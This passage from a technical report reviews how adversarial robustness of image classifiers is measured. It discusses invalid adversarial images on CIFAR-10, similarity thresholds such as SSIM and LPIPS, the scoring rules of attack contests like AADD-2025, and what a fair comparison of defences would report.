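The largest untested assumption is that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. No judge saw these images in their attacked form. If people misread 5 per cent of them, the human estimate would fall from 90.46 to about 86.8 per cent. The assumption also means that the human estimate can never be lower than the network's score. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that the attack targeted the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people would do on images designed to fool people.

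The agreement between the human estimate of 90.46 per cent and the ceiling from the loss formula is therefore weaker support than it looks. The ceiling depends on how the formula allows for the quality of the training images. A second version that did this differently gave an $E$ of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling from 90 to 87 per cent under the published conversion from loss to accuracy.

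### One list for every defence

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing test images from the benchmark if AutoAttack can make them invalid. This is straightforward for a single network but harder when comparing defences, because the attack produces different images for each network. An original that becomes unreadable when one network is attacked may stay clear when another is attacked.

Removing the same 727 images for every network would favour the network that produced the list, because it failed on all of them. Suppose another network also scores 7,371 out of 10,000, but gets 100 of the 727 right. On the shortened test it would score 7,271 out of 9,273, or 78.4 per cent, while the original network would score 79.5 per cent, even though the two did equally well on the full test.

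The alternative is to label each defence's failures separately, which takes a lot of work. The three researchers gave 15,774 labels for this one network, including labels for the original images. Mądry and colleagues' network fails on more than twice as many images.

There is good evidence that invalid images are more common among the failures of strong defences than among those of weak ones, which is when separate labelling matters most. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports experiments where people categorised slightly altered pictures. Alterations from standard networks hardly changed people's answers, but alterations in the same small range from networks trained to be robust strongly disrupted those answers, and could steer people towards a category chosen in advance.

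A study of networks' categories suggests why. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident. They then measured how many independent directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

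$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If all the variance lies in one direction, $d$ is 1, and if it is spread equally over every direction, $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

Real photographs of one class had a $d$ of about 10. An undefended network had a $d$ of about 3,060, so the images it labels "cat" can vary in almost any direction, and most of these variations look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, including the one from Bartoldson and colleagues, $d$ fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Only the most robust networks produced samples that people could recognise, and only for a few classes such as horses, dogs and deer. This correlation doesn't prove that a smaller $d$ causes robustness, but it fits the simplified model at the start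 of this report, in which a robust classifier relies on the same features as people do.

If the pattern holds for AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10, removing invalid images would tend to widen the best defences' lead. Bartoldson and colleagues' labels cover only one network, so they are not enough to confirm this.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The 727 invalid images amount to 7.3 per cent of the test set, slightly more than the 7.2 points separating the top eleven entries in the April 2026 version of RobustBench. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues is first at 73.71 per cent, and the best entry that comes from another team and doesn't build on it has 71.07 per cent. Counting invalid images as failed attacks would put the other team's network in the lead if more than 34 per cent of its 2,893 failures were invalid, compared with 28 per cent for the current leader. The evidence above makes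 a higher share unlikely for a slightly less robust network, but using different judges could also produce a difference this large.

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step, applied after training, that evens out small variations in a network's features. Adding it to the leader's network raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28 per cent, so some sources, including Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), list the combination as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench ranks it second because a different attack, which replaces the added step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. An earlier version of MeanSparse, built on the rival with 71.07 per cent, scored 72.08 per cent under AutoAttack and 68.94 per cent under the stronger attack. Both results under the stronger attack are below the reported accuracy of the original networks.

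Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a still higher robust accuracy of 76.4 per cent, up from 74.1, after replacing the last stage of the leading network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7 to 91.9 per cent. RobustBench doesn't list the result, which comes from Wang's own set of attacks. That set appears slightly weaker than AutoAttack, since the unmodified network scores 74.1 per cent against it and 73.71 against AutoAttack. The new stage also makes discrete choices that block ordinary gradients, so Wang had to attack it through substitute networks. After what happened to MeanSparse, the 76.4 per cent needs testing by someone else before it counts as a record.

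### Whether a similarity threshold would have caught them

Hameed and György's threshold of SSIM ≥ 0.7 would have excluded almost none of the 727. At a limit of 8/255, the lower bound worked out earlier for whole-image SSIM is about 0.986 for a photograph of ordinary contrast and 0.93 for a faint or very dark one.

A similarity threshold of 0.99 would sort the images mainly by the contrast of the originals, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks tend to use most of the permitted change on every image. It would reject some images that no longer fit their label, since low-contrast images seem to change class more easily. But it would also reject many valid low-contrast images and keep any high-contrast image that had changed class, such as a horse that now looks like a dog.

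LPIPS has no such floor, so arithmetic can't settle the question. A version built on a robust network is more promising, because such a network may respond to the features that turned the horse into a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues report neither SSIM nor LPIPS for their images. Their 2,629 labels would make a good test, because all the images come from the same network and the same limit. An evaluator would compute the score for each image and check whether any threshold separates the 727 from the 1,902.

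No measure can be expected to separate the images perfectly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that a distance in complete agreement with human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Complete agreement means that every image lies closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance, one labelled photograph from each of the ten classes would be enough to classify any new image without error, because the new image would always be closest to the photograph that shares its label.

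The proof doesn't rule out measures that are useful but sometimes wrong. Filtering is also easier than the task the distance must perform in the proof, because a filter only compares an altered image with its own original, whose label the evaluator already knows.

### When the label changes and the classifier's answer doesn't

Filtering and relabelling both start from images that the classifier got wrong, so they miss the opposite error, in which someone changes an image so that people give it a new label but the classifier keeps the old one. Standard scoring counts this as a successful defence. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* calls such images invariance adversarial examples, because the classifier's answer doesn't change when people's label does.

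The paper tests for this error on MNIST. For each digit, an automated search finds the closest training image from another class, after shifting and rotating the candidates slightly. It then changes the digit towards that image as far as the limit allows. A separate version changes as few pixels as possible. It turned one 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for comparison. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

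| Limit | Automated search | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels changed | 55% | not reported |

The researchers then tested classifiers on the digits whose label had changed for people. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33 per cent of the time, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD at the same limit never gave it. These percentages come from only a few dozen digits, but the other robust classifiers tested also did worse than the undefended one. In a further series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training ε rose, and it was already below the undefended network's level when ε was less than 0.1.

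A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still mislabel images whose correct label has changed. One classifier is proven to keep the correct label on at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change within an L∞ limit of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but the classifier kept the original label on images where it should have changed its answer.

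Such stability doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't affect that clue, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still agreed less often than an undefended network.

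The labels from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the same conflict exists on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To get a perfect score on the original benchmark, a classifier would have to give about 284 images labels that most of the judges rejected. A classifier that always agreed with the majority of these judges could score at most 97.2 per cent. It might score lower, because AutoAttack searched only for images that fool one particular network, not for images that people would label differently.

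Adversarial training may encourage this kind of error. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse image altered by the weaker PGD attack they use during training, and it already looks like something between a horse and a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse. They suggest removing such images from training as well, but did not test how common these images are.

### Robustness and human categories

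If the most robust classifiers also categorized images most like people do, the robustness leaderboard could be used in place of human labels. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using images on which robust classifiers disagree. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched an image generator's output for images that the two confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these images, with ten people judging each image.

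The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. The design fixes the classifiers' average at 50 per cent, because the two being compared always disagree and the person has to side with one of them. The experiment does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a classifier with human-like categories would have reached 86 to 88 per cent.

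Seventeen other robust classifiers from RobustBench provide better evidence, because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy under attack did not predict which of the 17 agreed with people most.

This seems to conflict with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that the most robust networks come closest to human categories. The range of networks probably explains much of the difference. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks with robust accuracies from 0 to about 74 per cent, whereas Reznik and colleagues drew their 17 from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries. Robustness may predict closeness to human categories when defended networks are compared with undefended ones, but not when good defences are compared with each other. The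 images also differ, because those from the generator are not small alterations of photographs, and adversarial training does not directly prepare a network for images so far from its training data.

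## Scoring rules that combine attack success with image quality

Under both filtering and human relabelling, an altered image either counts as a success or doesn't. Several competitions give partial credit instead, so a success earns more when the image stays close to its original. The organisers wanted to rank attacks, but an evaluator could use the same rules to rank defences.

### SSIM as a weight

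AADD-2025 was a contest for attacks on deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label an image as real or AI-generated. Thirteen teams altered AI-generated images so that detectors would call them real, as Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), who organised it, report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*. The winners, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, give the scoring rule as

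$$\text{score} = \sum_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{SSIM}(x_k, x'_k)\,\left[f(x'_k) = \text{real}\right],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if detector $f$ calls the altered image real and 0 otherwise. Each success earns its SSIM and each failure earns nothing. With 1,403 images and four detectors, a perfect score would be 5,612. The winning score was 2,740.

IPLab, the University of Catania group that ran the contest, says it gave teams two of the detectors and hid the other two until the evaluation. Seo, Baek and colleagues came second with 2,709 points. Their later paper, *MIG-COW* (2025), gives a breakdown for a slightly better version of their attack, which would have won. The table compares this version with two standard attacks, with success rates in per cent.

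| Attack | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | ViT-B/16 (hidden) | DenseNet121-DCT (hidden) | Average SSIM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.45 | 60.37 | 0.50 | 7.98 | 0.930 | 1,655 |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 88.03 | 93.94 | 3.42 | 9.10 | 0.910 | 2,485 |
| Seo and colleagues' attack | 100 | 99.93 | 3.50 | 10.83 | 0.914 | 2,747 |

About 93 per cent of the best attack's points came from the two detectors that the teams already had. An attack that fooled those two every time with almost no change to the images, but never fooled the hidden detectors, could score up to 2,806, more than the winner. SSIM differed by only 0.02 between the three attacks, so it hardly affected their order, and PGD came last even though it kept its images closest to the originals.

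The total also doesn't show how a team balanced attack success against image quality. The winners' attack had an average SSIM of 0.78 in their own tests. If their contest entry was similar, each image fooled about 2.5 of the four detectors on average. The second-place entry, which finished 31 points behind, had an SSIM of 0.92 and fooled an average of 2.1 detectors per image.

The next edition, described in IPLab's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2026), added LPIPS to the score. The organisers also applied random compression and other processing to the images, of the kind social media sites use, before running the detectors on them, so an attack now has to work after that processing as well.

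In another 2026 contest, entrants altered scenes filmed by six cameras, and written questions about those scenes, to make a model answer wrongly. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) gives the score for each answer as the product of three factors: its wrongness out of 100, the average similarity of the six views to the originals, and 0.99 to the power of a count of text changes. Ten text changes therefore lower the score by about 10 per cent. Because similarity is averaged over the cameras, an attacker can ruin one view with little loss of score. Five untouched views and one with a similarity of 0.4 still average 0.9.

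### Human judges in the score

A 2021 contest held with CVPR, a computer vision conference, used people for its final ranking. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, selected 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target networks labelled correctly, and split them between three rounds. The first two rounds used an automatic score,

$$100 \times \text{success rate} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{F}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(D - 0.2)},$$

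where $F$ is the Fréchet distance between the original and altered sets, capped at 200, and $D$ is the LPIPS distance, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.7. An LPIPS distance up to 0.2 costs nothing, 0.45 cuts the score by 29 per cent, and 0.7 or more reduces it to zero. The organisers included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from submitting unrelated adversarial images that they had found online.

In the last round, five people compared each successful image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality grade, from 1 to 5, divided by 5. (The paper's list of grades puts the best quality at 1, but its formula gives higher scores for higher grades and the winners treat 5 as the maximum, so the list is probably reversed.) An image in which the object is barely identifiable still earns a fifth of the score of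 a perfect one.

| Team | Success rate, second round | Automatic score, second round | Final human score (out of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv finished second despite having the lowest success rate of these five teams in both automatic rounds. Chen, Mao and colleagues credit the good visual quality of its images, but figures from the winning team, AdvRandom, suggest that GoodAdv placed second because it fooled the final network more often, even though its images were worse than AdvRandom's. AdvRandom put its own average quality at 2.85 out of 5 and GoodAdv's at 2.3, counting images with a changed meaning as zero. If those quality figures are right, dividing each final score by 1,000 times the average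 quality gives success rates of about 78 per cent for AdvRandom and 92 per cent for GoodAdv.

Many combinations of attack success and image quality give the same total score, so the total alone can be misread. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), a later paper by the winning team, shows that any score of this type equals the success rate multiplied by the average reward per success. If organisers publish both factors, readers can see which one decided the ranking.

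### What weights and thresholds reward

Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 per cent of images, always with an SSIM of 0.6, and attack B succeeds on 60 per cent, always with an SSIM of 0.95.

| Rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 90% | 60% |
| Success weighted by SSIM | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Success with SSIM of at least 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Success with SSIM of at least 0.7 | 0% | 60% |

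With weighting, the two attacks nearly tie, and A would lead if its success rate rose to 96 per cent. Extra distortion raises the score whenever it increases the success rate by a larger proportion than it lowers SSIM. Pei and colleagues report that a conventional attack, tested on a detector not used to create it, succeeded on 5, 15 and 43 per cent of images at limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with average SSIMs of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.60. Multiplying each pair gives 0.05, 0.12 and 0.26, so the version with the most distortion scores highest by a wide margin. An SSIM threshold of 0.7 would probably reject most of that version's images.

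(Those SSIM values are far below what whole-image SSIM allows for ordinary photographs at these limits. Pei and colleagues therefore probably averaged SSIM over small windows, and 0.7 on their scale is a looser requirement than 0.7 on Hameed and György's.)

With a similarity threshold of 0.7, an image at 0.71 scores the same as one at 0.99 and an image at 0.69 scores nothing, so an attacker who knows the rule will use all the permitted change. A threshold suits an evaluator who needs to know whether an image still fits its label, because an attack that turns a horse into a dog should get no partial credit. Weighting each success by similarity suits a contest like AADD-2025, where the true label never changes, because an AI-generated face remains AI-generated however much someone edits it. In that contest, SSIM measures how much of the original picture the attacker kept, which is a matter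 of degree.

The two rules are closely related. If no successful image has a negative SSIM, then

$$\text{SSIM-weighted success} = \int_0^1 P(S \text{ and } \mathrm{SSIM} \ge \zeta)\,d\zeta,$$

which is the area under the curve of filtered success against the threshold. Attack A's curve stays at 0.9 until the threshold passes 0.6 and then drops to zero, for an area of 0.54. Weighting therefore averages the filtered success rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and 70 per cent of that range lies below the 0.7 that Hameed and György chose. An evaluator who distrusts low thresholds could average only from 0.7 to 1, which gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Readers can calculate either average from a published curve, but they can't recover the curve from a single weighted score.

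### Several measures side by side

Some recent papers report image quality separately instead of combining it with attack success in one score. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine quality measures, including LPIPS, a multi-scale version of SSIM and the Fréchet distance. It argues that individual measures can disagree about adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against any one of them. Using nine measures makes the results harder to game, but it doesn't determine which attack is better when the measures disagree.

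In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks at five L∞ limits on seven networks, using four sets of medical images such as chest X-rays and skin lesions. Across 3,500 combinations, attack success was only weakly correlated with SSIM (−0.11) and almost uncorrelated with L2 distance (0.03) and PSNR, the rescaled squared error (−0.04). The three image measures were strongly correlated with each other, with absolute correlations of at least 0.87. They conclude that the success rate alone is an inadequate measure of robustness and argue for using multiple measures.

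Their conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday ImageNet objects and did not retrain them on the medical images. They also define success as the share of images misclassified after the attack, which can include images that the network got wrong beforehand. This may explain why success hardly changed when the limit grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. On one family of networks it stayed between 93.1 and 94.1 per cent when the attacker had full access. A success rate that varies so little can't correlate strongly with any measure of image quality. In the deepfake tests by Pei and colleagues, by contrast, success rose eightfold as SSIM fell.

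SSIM and L2 are correlated because most of these attacks spread changes over the whole image up to a fixed limit, and all three image measures mainly track that limit. Reporting all three therefore adds little, and a measure of something else, such as whether people still recognise the object, would add more.

*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) tests attacks on a classifier that identifies where an image came from. In 14 of 64 cases, the classifier gave the attacker's desired answer before any attack, so the paper excludes them and measures success on the other 50. Counting all 64 would have given an attack that did nothing a 22 per cent success rate. In one setting, the attack succeeded 45 times with a median SSIM of 0.978. According to the paper, any claim about human perception would need a separate test.

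### Whether attackers need similar images

All these rules depend on similarity to the original image, but real attackers may not care about it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Researchers often cite subtly altered stop signs as a danger to self-driving cars, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original to resemble.

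They also showed that a similarity limit can exclude effective attacks that leave the image readable. They attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, then the strongest defence within the usual L∞ limit, by changing only background pixels at least a short distance from the digit. Every digit remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at random angles until the network misclassified it, which took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of how the network worked. The background changes are so large in every Lp distance that a limit loose enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits. The changed images would probably fail most SSIM thresholds too, so filtering by SSIM would count an attack that always succeeded as a failure.

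An even simpler attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Its images have an SSIM of 1, so no threshold excludes them, and the attack works better against any defence that lowers clean accuracy. An attack success rate calculated on correctly classified images excludes these mistakes. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

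In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to limit how much an attacker may change images and text. First, people decide the correct label, so an image is adversarial only if people would still give it the original one. Second, people often see the same image as the machine and would notice extreme noise. Their own attack was on the program that Gmail used to identify file types and send attachments to the right malware scanner. Neither reason applies to malware, because a file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, however many bytes the attacker has changed.

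An evaluator who drops the similarity limit still has to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues describe a small distance limit as a way of copying labels, because a person labels the original once and every image close to it inherits that label. Without the limit, the evaluator needs another source for the label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that was unambiguous to people, with no original to compare it with. For malware, the evaluator can run the file to determine its label. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest testing defences on families of changes known to preserve content, such as their background edits, and keeping some of those families out of training.

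A similarity threshold therefore takes less work than labelling every altered image, and it should be as loose as the labels allow. Measuring the amount of change can still be useful where no label depends on it. Nasr and colleagues report success by the number of bytes changed, because this number shows how hard an attack is and helps to compare defences. Changing 13 bytes fooled the original program in 90 per cent of cases, while an attacker with ample resources needed 50 bytes to fool the defended version in 20 per cent. Nasr and colleagues set no cut-off, so the choice of threshold can't affect the comparison.

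### What a fair comparison would report

Contests rank attacks against a fixed set of classifiers, but ranking defences requires an attack designed for each one. In AADD-2025, the images from Seo and colleagues fooled ResNet50 every time but ViT-B/16 only 3.5 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that ViT-B/16 is robust, because nobody had built the images to fool it. The attack must also be adapted to each similarity threshold, because if an evaluator uses an unadapted attack and discards the images that fail the threshold, the defence will look more robust than it is.

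The evaluator should then publish the success rate over a range of thresholds, state which images the rate is calculated over, and have people check at what threshold the labels start to be wrong. The table shows how fully four existing practices meet these requirements.

| Practice | Range of thresholds | Attack adapted to defence and threshold | Denominator | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
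| RobustBench | No, one ε per ranking | To each defence, at that ε | All test images | No |
| AADD-2025 | No, one total | Only to the two released detectors | None, a raw sum | No |
| CVPR 2021 contest | No, one total | No, teams attacked substitute networks | None, a raw sum over images first labelled correctly | Yes, for every success |
| Hameed and György | Yes, for SSIM | To each defence, but not to each threshold | Correctly classified images | Only by the researchers' own eyes |

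Leaderboards with a fixed ε use the strongest attacks. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every defence, and lists a lower robust accuracy when a specially designed attack produces one. But it reports accuracy at only one ε and doesn't check that the images still fit their labels. Research papers also still commonly use a single limit. *ARMOR++* (2026) runs its attacks at 8/255 unless it states otherwise, even though its images come from AADD-2025, a contest that scored similarity image by image. Scionis and colleagues cover a whole range of limits, but only for Lp distances.

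The denominator of the attack success rate is easy to report. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues publish clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy side by side. Fazlija and colleagues add that the original image should have only one correct label, a condition that ImageNet studies often overlook. Otherwise an attacker can claim success for moving the classifier from one valid answer to another, such as from "desk" to "computer" in a photograph that shows both.

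The human check is the most expensive requirement, but a sample of images is enough. An evaluator could show people a random sample of successful images that scored just above the threshold, without the originals, and ask them to choose a label for each. If 5 of 100 images no longer fit their original label, the true share is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. A second sample from just below the threshold would show how many valid images the filter discards. Each defence needs its own samples, because successful attacks on a strong defence may change an image's correct label more often than successful attacks on a weak one.
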